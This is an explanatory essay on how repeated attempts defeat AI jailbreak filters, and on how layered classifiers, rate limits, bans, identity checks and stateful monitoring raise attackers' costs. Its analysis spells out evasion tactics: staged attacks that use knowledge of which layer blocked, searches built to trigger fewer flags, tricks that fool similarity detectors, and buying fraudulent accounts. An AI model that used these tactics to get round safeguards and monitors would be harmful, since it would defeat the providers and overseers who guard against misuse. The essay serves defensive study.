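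Training defences show most clearly how testing on a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard set and 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers learned the same lesson from image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little lasting protection. Generating new attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of change the training covered.

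Keeping a defence's design secret helped a little. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time when given its design.

These results show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure the resources an attacker would need to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed plenty of computing, and in the tests of filter models their search program received the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers never see. They accept that such filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Zhan, Fang and colleagues also broke defences in an earlier study with a lower success threshold, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection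 Attacks on LLM Agents*, getting past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

People did even better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every scenario in a selected set, while the program beat 69%. But the participants had an advantage, because having hundreds of people try the same scenario is a form of best-of-N.

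### Anthropic's classifiers against human testers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to catch attacks that nobody has seen yet. The company wrote a constitution, a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden content, and generated training examples from it. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and required 23.7% more computation.

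The 4.4% came from a fixed set of generated attacks, so tests with people are more informative. In a two-month contest described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. None succeeded, despite a prize of up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports a later public test, in February 2025, in which 339 people made over 300,000 attempts. Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

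That version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so it could miss harm that was visible only in the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request, and then split the work into two stages to save computation. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal calculations. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

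The researchers tested each design with people who tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production requests refused | Computing cost, relative to the first design |
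|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but its lead over the first design is uncertain. If both were equally easy to break, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on the final design, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. The saving in computing is certain, and it came from better design.

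The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, a fall of 87%. But the older design, as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues, refused only 0.073% of production requests, so the change in architecture accounts for little of that fall. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 of every million requests, a count that includes any harmful requests it was right to refuse.

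Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in the 1,736 hours of testing. However, experts outside the contest did find some for the two-stage design without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The automated search that AISI reported a month after the paper also beat classifiers Anthropic was using. The testing is therefore good evidence of resistance to people working mostly by hand, but weak evidence about attackers who can automate the search.

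### When do two layers multiply?

A defender can also add a second filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that, if layers fail independently, the probability of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would then together miss 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

If the errors are correlated, the product is too low. When both filters miss a share m of attacks and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

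m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

The first term is the product for independent filters, and the second is the covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes that each have probability m. When m is small, m² is so small that even a weak correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The table assumes that m is 1% and that an attacker's attempts are independent.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks that both filters miss | Success within 1,000 attempts |
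|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1% | over 99.99% |

Filters can have correlated errors even if separate teams build them and share nothing. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently developed programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and both filters always catch them, while each filter independently misses 10% of the rest. Each filter then misses 1% of all attacks, but both miss 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their errors were uncorrelated overall. An attacker who can retry will also move towards the hard cases, where the second filter adds least. The same paper cites evidence that language models from different companies agree on most of the cases that both get wrong, so buying the second filter from a different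 company may not help much.

A layer that uses different evidence can help more. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. However, they chose each combination's weights using the same data they scored it on, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new system.

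The correlation between strong filters is hard to measure because they fail so rarely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied seven jailbreak defences, one of which blocked 96% of the attacks on the first model tested. Nearly every measured correlation involving that defence was close to zero, but this doesn't show whether it would fail alongside the others under a better attack. The paper concludes that this kind of analysis works for weak defences but reveals little about strong ones.

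The miss rates of two filters multiply only if either filter can block an attack on its own. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the second stage checks only what the first flags, which saves computation but lets through any attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage misses 0.1% of attacks and the second misses 1% of those it receives, the system misses about 1.1%, slightly more than the second stage would alone. To keep the first stage's misses low, Anthropic set its probe to pass on about 5.5% of all traffic, over 100 times the share that the system refuses.

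Combining filters also doesn't multiply the number of attempts needed if the attacker can see which filter blocked each one. With two independent filters that each miss 1%, an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can beat the first filter, keep what worked and then start on the second needs about 200, or 100 for each filter. This works only if the solution for one filter doesn't spoil the solution for the other.

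*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an open model with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The defence was allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products. An earlier attack, which reworded each request persuasively up to 40 times, never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests. A staged attack, which dealt with the layers in turn and used information about which one had blocked an attempt, succeeded on 71%. The staged attack did worse than the earlier one against the same model without classifiers, so a test on the bare model would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

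A provider can make this harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer acted. The response time may still reveal the layer, since a blocked request comes back sooner than a blocked answer. The attack can also work without this information. When McKenzie and colleagues prepared it on a different set of filters, without access to the real one, it still succeeded on 33% of the requests.

### Verdicts that an attacker can redraw

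Some defences avoid running a second model by instructing the chatbot to check each request before answering it. SAGE, one such defence, puts the check and the answer in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues compared it with LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate classifier that screens requests. They tested both on the model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

| Defence | Single attempts that yielded nothing harmful | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
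|---|---|---|
| Self-check (SAGE) | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

The self-check let through about 23 harmful replies in 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests. The classifier let through about 444, but these fell on only 10 requests, an average of 44 each. The difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to rank the two defences. The percentages cover the whole system, including refusals by Gemma itself, so they don't measure how accurately either defence recognises harm. By the stricter count described earlier, the attacker got no usable details from most of the requests where the self-check failed.

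The failures were scattered because the self-check's verdict was partly random. The chatbot writes the verdict as it writes any other text, by choosing words with some randomness, so an attacker who resends a message gets a new verdict as well as a new answer. A separate classifier with a fixed rule gives the same message the same verdict every time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that making a filter random always favours an attacker who can retry. If a fixed filter and a random one each miss 1% of messages, an attacker who sends the same message 100 times has a 1% chance of getting past the fixed filter and up to a 63% chance of getting past the random one.

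Lucas and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier that adds random noise to several copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Using the same noise every time stopped its accuracy from falling as the number of attempts grew. Another defence did worse with one fixed noise pattern, classifying 67% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the random original. Switching between three fixed patterns made up the whole difference, so the defence needed some variety in its noise but did not need the noise to be unpredictable.

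To isolate the effect in language models, Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. This also makes the answers less varied, so they ran the same test with no defence and with SelfDefend, which gets its verdict from a separate model that always runs at temperature zero. The table gives the number of requests broken within 100 attempts, first with randomness and then without.

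| Model | No defence | Self-check (SAGE) | Separate check (SelfDefend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness eliminated far more of the self-check's failures than the separate check's on the three smaller models. On the largest, the difference pointed the same way but could be chance. Without randomness, the self-check was the stronger defence on Qwen and Gemma, so its weakness came from repeated sampling rather than poor judgement. A provider can rarely run a whole chatbot at temperature zero, because users want varied answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend moving the verdict into a separate, deterministic call. They did not measure how much delay or computing this would add, or how many harmless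 requests it would block.

A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text stops attackers from getting past it by repetition, but not by rewording. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that sent one fixed disguise of each request 100 times beat LlamaGuard on 13 requests. When the wording inside the disguise changed each time, it beat LlamaGuard on 57. Zhang and colleagues tried undoing the changes first, so that all variants would count as one attempt. Their program standardised capital letters, spacing and special characters, but it didn't unscramble letters, so all 100 random variants of each request were still different afterwards.

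### A wider safety margin

Lowering the filter's blocking threshold, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, affects every candidate, including those nobody has seen. Suppose each request gets a suspicion score, and the scores of legitimate requests and of an attacker's candidates each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, with the attacker's average five units higher. A threshold that misses 1% of the attacker's candidates then blocks 0.4% of legitimate requests. Lowering it by one unit cuts the misses to 0.04%, which reduces the attacker's chance of success within 1,000 attempts from near certainty to 35%. It also blocks 4.7% of legitimate requests, about 12 times as many as before. If the attacker then finds a style of wording that looks one unit less suspicious, the filter again misses 1% of the candidates but still blocks 4.7% of legitimate requests.

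Anthropic made this choice on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and was available only to selected partners. To release Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocked requests a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch.

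The margin also makes a narrow success less useful to an attacker. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the threshold reaches requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous anyway. The attacker has to get much further past the threshold to reach the behaviour the classifiers are meant to block.

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5 on June 12. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

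The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described it as narrow. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak reached only into the margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison.

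Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to a technique the defender has already seen, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block a different one. Even with the known technique, if the miss rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who kept retrying would eventually get through, though Anthropic says the responses that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

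Both measures burdened legitimate users. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to a more detailed list that Anthropic published in July, the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They deliberately block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, because they can't detect who has permission. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that a later update made the biology classifier block many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

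In the same publication, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on effort, how easy the technique is to obtain, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of task it works on. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would therefore rate at or near the bottom if Anthropic's comparison is right.

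The draft is less clear about retries. It measures effort in human work, and Anthropic's description gives a low score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries. But a technique that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts takes days of human work if a person retries by hand and almost none if a script does it, so the same jailbreak could deserve a low score or a high one.

### What formal guarantees cover

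A mathematical guarantee would be the strongest answer to retries, because it would make p zero for every candidate of a certain kind. Such guarantees exist for image classifiers. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) recounts, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to get one from randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Lucas and colleagues tested. If a share q of the noisy copies of a picture gets the winning label and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the picture smaller than

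R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and R measures the total change across all pixels. With σ = 0.5 and q = 99%, R is 1.16. In practice the defender estimates q from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than absolutely.

An attacker can try a billion altered pictures within the guaranteed distance of the original and all will fail, but the guarantee doesn't apply to pictures further away. It also ensures only that the verdict won't change, so if the classifier was wrong about the original picture, it will be wrong about every picture within that distance.

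Both limits matter much more for text. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no obvious way to add a little noise to one. A defender can count changed characters instead, but that count measures meaning poorly. Deleting the three letters of "not" can reverse what a sentence means, and a harmful request keeps its meaning when translated, even though nearly every character changes. A guarantee for all texts within ten characters of a known attack therefore misses almost all the alternatives a language model could write.

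SmoothLLM, the first jailbreak defence with a formal guarantee, randomly changes characters in several copies of a request and combines the replies. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from two known attacks. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but also makes it depend on attacks that are already known.

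*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defence that works with any language model and reports good results against adaptive attacks. Repeated attempts are a harder test, as Zhang and colleagues found with SemanticSmooth, a related defence that takes a vote over five paraphrases of a request and has no guarantee against such attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of single attempts from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. The defence had an advantage in this test because its internal judge could read the undisguised request.

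*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and shows that filtering the answers can be infeasible too. The proof shows only that such models can exist, so filters may still work on the models people use today. It also applies to filters that have access only to the model's inputs and outputs. A probe that reads the model's internal calculations, like the one in Anthropic's newer system, has more information than those filters do.

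## Can limits, bans and monitoring make retries expensive?

Rate limits, bans and monitoring reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, by slowing them down or penalising each failure. They don't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because they don't make a filter better at recognising attacks. The automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers used 660,000 queries and cost about $330 in total, or a twentieth of a cent per query. But the companies had agreed not to ban the researchers' accounts, and an ordinary attacker would have had to keep replacing banned accounts.

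### Rate limits

A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, delays an attacker who keeps retrying but doesn't stop them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an account can make ten attempts a day, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a 95% chance within 30 days.

The limit also has to be high enough for the heaviest legitimate users. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service then allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, 660,000 queries take about six hours. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) cites Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day as an example. Under that limit, the same search would take 275 days on one account, but 275 accounts could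 finish it in a day because a limit on each account, like arXiv's cap on papers per submitter, doesn't limit the total.

Rate limits are least effective against attacks that need few attempts. About half of Franco's successful tree searches against the Fable models needed only their first step, so a limit strict enough to stop those searches would make the chatbot useless.

### What a ban costs the attacker

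A ban makes failure expensive because the attacker has to pay for a new account. If an account costs a, the provider bans it after k flags, and the filter flags a share f of attempts, the average cost of an attempt rises from c to

c + f · a/k

Suppose the filter flags half of the 660,000 queries, the provider bans an account after ten flags, and a new account costs $1. The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, which cost $33,000, a hundred times the query bill.

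Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. Davies and colleagues report that their search caused many flags but don't say how many. In attacks on an image classifier that returned only a label, Debenedetti and colleagues found that between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. Half is a plausible share for an efficient search, because a yes-or-no answer carries the most information when both outcomes are equally likely. With blind sampling against a strong filter, nearly every attempt would be flagged.

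For the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's rules, under which Meta blocks a user from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. An AI company might act sooner on requests about biological weapons. If it banned every account at the first flag, the attacker would need 330,000 accounts.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies some of these prices to the search, still assuming a ban after ten flags.

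| Price of one verification | Half of queries flagged (33,000 accounts) | 84% flagged (55,440 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Russia) | $2,640 | $4,435 |
| $0.26 (United States) | $8,580 | $14,414 |
| $1.00 (original assumption) | $33,000 | $55,440 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $162,690 | $273,319 |

Even at the lowest price, the accounts cost eight times as much as the queries. The prices cover only the text-message check, though, and the published examples don't include an AI service. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If buyers pay for the failures too, a 21% success rate raises the US price from $0.26 to about $1.24.

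Bans make a good filter more valuable. If the provider flags every failed attempt and bans an account after ten flags, an attacker facing a filter that stops 99% of attempts uses about ten accounts per success. A filter that stops 99.9% raises that to about 100 accounts, which increases the cost per success from $2.60 to $26 at the US price.

A universal jailbreak weakens this deterrent, because the attacker triggers most of the flags while searching for it and few when using it afterwards. If an attacker spends $33,000 on accounts and then asks 1,000 questions, the accounts add $33 to the cost of each question. The $33,000 would deter someone who wants a single answer, but it is a modest addition for a group that has already paid for months of expert work.

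Legitimate users also get flagged. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of ordinary requests, so a typical customer would reach ten flags after about 20,000 requests. Most people never send that many, but a company might in a day. False flags are also more common in some subjects. If the filter flagged, say, 2% of a biologist's requests, they would reach ten flags after about 500. A provider can reduce this harm by having a person review an account before banning it, or by counting flags as a share of requests, though an attacker can lower that share by sending harmless requests.

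### Fewer flags for the same information

Researchers used to rank attacks by the total number of queries they needed. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure when flags lead to bans, and propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Every query has a basic cost, c₀, and a query that the system flags has an additional cost, c_flagged. One estimate, based on Facebook's and Twitter's rules, is that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

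If bans depend on flagged queries, an attacker can search in a way that triggers fewer flags. The usual way to find the point where a classifier's verdict changes is binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range, and about half of its queries are flagged. The attacker can instead start on the permitted side and move in small steps until the first flag. This takes more queries, but only one of them is flagged.

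Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified attack needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If each account is banned after seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

Reducing flags isn't always worth the extra queries. For attacks that used a different measure of how much a picture had changed, the stealthiest version reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. A provider that also limits total queries would make that trade unattractive.

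Nobody has published the same comparison for jailbreak searches, but information theory gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If the filter flagged 10% of queries instead of 50%, each answer would carry at most 0.47 bits instead of one. The attacker would need just over twice as many queries to learn the same amount, but would collect 57% fewer flags. In the worked example, the number of accounts would fall from 33,000 to about 14,000. This assumes the attacker can choose queries that each have a 10% chance of being flagged, which is much harder with text than with pictures.

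### Identity checks and the supply of accounts

Stricter identity checks raise the price of a replacement account. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. A verification cost about 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. Higher prices in some countries protect a service only if it refuses phone numbers from cheaper ones, because otherwise attackers will buy those.

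Operators have already run accounts on the scale of the worked example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and these campaigns did it without permission. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy service that resold access to Claude ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

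A later campaign was faster. According to TIC's en la Web's *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (2026), which draws on press reports, Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That network averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, so the entire 660,000-query search would equal about one day of its traffic.

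These campaigns are better evidence that attackers can get accounts than that the accounts would stay open during a jailbreak search. Most requests meant to copy a model look harmless individually. Accounts in the June campaign averaged more than 1,100 exchanges each, whereas an account used in the search would reach ten flags after about 20 queries.

Attackers can also avoid buying accounts one by one. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) examines freely available software that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk, each with access to Claude through a programming tool. One seller offered access to Claude for six cents on the dollar. At that price, an attacker may pay less per query than an honest customer, even after allowing for bans. However, the software generates randomised details for its fake browsers, and Dekker found that these can help defenders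 recognise the accounts.

Checks on new customers don't stop attackers who take over existing accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, mentions stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid account. Practitioners interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, say that verification and a second login step can greatly reduce unauthorised access, with some inconvenience for legitimate users. They were discussing advertising platforms, but the same measures apply to paid AI accounts.

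Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds that fraudsters exploited most. In October it reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data taken by model copiers by 90% to 99% (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). If each account yielded that much less data, a copier would need ten to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount. The estimate can't include copying that Anthropic failed to detect.

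### Detecting a search from its queries

A provider can also look for accounts that send many similar queries, as attackers do when they improve a candidate step by step. Ordinary users rarely do this. Chen and colleagues built the first detector based on this pattern, for image classifiers. It stored each account's queries and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average similarity was too high, it raised an alarm and the provider would close the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause an alarm.

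| Attack on the protected classifier | Success rate | Queries | Alarms, or accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack that estimates the best direction | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Standard attack that follows the boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Best disguised attack | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

For both standard attacks, the detector raised an alarm about every 51 queries, almost as soon as it had 50 earlier pictures to compare. The disguised attack used a neural network to alter each picture so that it looked different to the detector but got the same label from the classifier.

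Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker with a single account. If the provider stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could avoid detection by sending enough unrelated pictures to push the old queries out of the history. At Google's prices, the extra pictures would raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to about $1,500, while storage would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month. But an attacker who can buy accounts doesn't need the extra pictures, and 97 accounts cost about $25 at the average US verification price.

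Later detectors compared each query with everyone's recent queries, so opening more accounts didn't help attackers. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested one of them, Blacklight, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), and it stopped every standard attack. They then designed attacks that used rejections to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid detection. Success rates rose from near zero to nearly 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. The additional queries cost between $1 and $18.

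These detectors failed partly because they responded immediately, which let an attacker see which query caused a rejection and adjust the next one. Chen and colleagues had suggested waiting before closing an account, so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had been detected. By their estimate, delays that allowed at most 10% more queries would lower the number of accounts an attacker needs from 97 to about 88. The defender would accept that small reduction in order to hide how the detector works.

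A more sensitive detector would also flag more legitimate users, since they sometimes send similar pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attack queries such detectors can catch at a given false positive rate.

### Linking accounts on language-model services

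Batch-level monitoring applies the same idea to language models by looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations and accounts. Davies and colleagues, along with AISI, recommend it as a defence against their own attack, because the individual messages are hard to block but the search as a whole is conspicuous.

Much of the research concerns attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built tests for this kind of attack and found that defences which track earlier requests were promising. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works while agents are running. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately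 suspicious requests, a language model checks them together to determine whether they belong to one attack.

In simulated traffic, this monitor caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than one that evaluated each conversation separately. It added little delay for about 99% of requests, because the language model rarely had to read a whole group. During two months of testing by people who knew its design, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. An attacker who generates and selects candidates will often reuse variants in this way too.

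The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The simulations mixed in ten or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large service would have far more. Attackers can also make their candidates less alike. This is easy when sampling blindly with a language model, but harder in a guided search, which depends on comparing close variants. Monitoring for similarity therefore most hinders guided search, the method that beat the strongest classifiers.

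In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a provider can't tell which accounts belong together. They used 91 harmful programming tasks that attackers could split into acceptable requests, along with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. They counted a defence as useful only if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of these legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within those limits.

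An attacker with a fixed approach completed 47.2% of the tasks, while one who retried and learned from which requests the service allowed completed 99.4%. Sun and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed low rate of wrongly blocked requests, an attacker who keeps retrying from new accounts will almost certainly succeed, even against an ideal defence of this kind.

The result applies when an attacker can split a task into requests that legitimate users also make. A search for a jailbreak is easier to detect, because the filter flags many of its messages, which honest users have little reason to send. But in both cases, monitoring can only link accounts that have something in common. Anthropic identified coordinated accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and identical patterns of use. Proxy services hide such links by mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated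 customers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender needs reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

### Testing somewhere else

Limits, bans and monitoring don't affect attempts that the provider never receives, such as tests on a private copy of the filter. Suppose practice on a copy raises an attempt's chance of passing the real filter from 0.01% to 10%. If the provider bans each account after ten flags, the attacker then needs about one account per success instead of about 1,000.

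Practising on a copy helps that much only if the copy closely matches the real filter. Building a close copy can undo that benefit, because the attacker has to label training examples with the real filter, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that some of those examples will be flagged.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks prepared on other models. In two tests, this training lowered the attacks' success rates from 74% to 14% and from 59% to 16%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

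If a model with publicly available weights can give a good enough answer, attackers can run it on their own computers, where no provider can limit or ban them. Bans and monitoring therefore mainly protect the capabilities a service has beyond those of the best such model.

### How fast the defender responds

A defender can also shorten how long a successful attack works. Suppose a jailbreak costs $33,000 to find and the attacker uses it for 100 questions a day. If it works for 30 days, the search adds $11 to the cost of each answer. If the provider blocks it after one day, the search adds $330. Fast repairs and expensive accounts reinforce each other, because the attacker has to pay for a new search after each repair.

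To block a jailbreak quickly, the provider has to recognise it from a few examples. Davies and colleagues report that when Anthropic reproduced the automated search, it found preliminary evidence that training a classifier on successful attack texts may help it detect new ones from the same method. The classifier may have to detect nearly all of them, because a single run of the search later produced 135 working texts. If a fix independently blocked each text with 99% probability, there would still be a 74% chance that at least one got through.

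Anthropic also found that randomly switching between two similar classifiers may make an attacker's search harder, which seems to conflict with the evidence that randomness helps an attacker who retries. Switching could disrupt the search by making comparisons between candidates unreliable. But a text that gets past only one of the two classifiers still passes half the time, so an attacker who already has one needs two attempts on average.

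Attackers respond quickly too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic now shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Without this sharing, an attacker banned by one company can start again at another that has no record of them.

Defenders have even less time to stop phishing. When a campaign lasts less than three hours, as the one against 42,000 companies did, taking down its website a day later protects only people who open the email late. If people click as quickly as employees reported the emails in the study by Lain and colleagues, blocking the link after five minutes prevents about 90% of clicks, and blocking it after half an hour prevents 60–70%.

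A phisher can delay that response by spreading emails across organisations. If 9% of recipients report an email and the phisher writes to one person at each of 100 companies, about 91 companies receive no report. A mail provider that serves all 100 can combine the reports and remove the remaining copies if it can recognise them.

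## Which defences work even when the filter fails?

Repeated guessing is useless against a long random key. A 128-bit key, a common length in encryption, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have about a one in 11 billion chance of finding the right one. Failed guesses don't help either, because a near miss looks like any other failure.

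A key check also avoids the usual trade-off with false positives, because a longer key is harder to guess but still admits anyone who has it. This works only while the key is random and secret, so instead of guessing, attackers try to steal it or trick its owner into using it for them.

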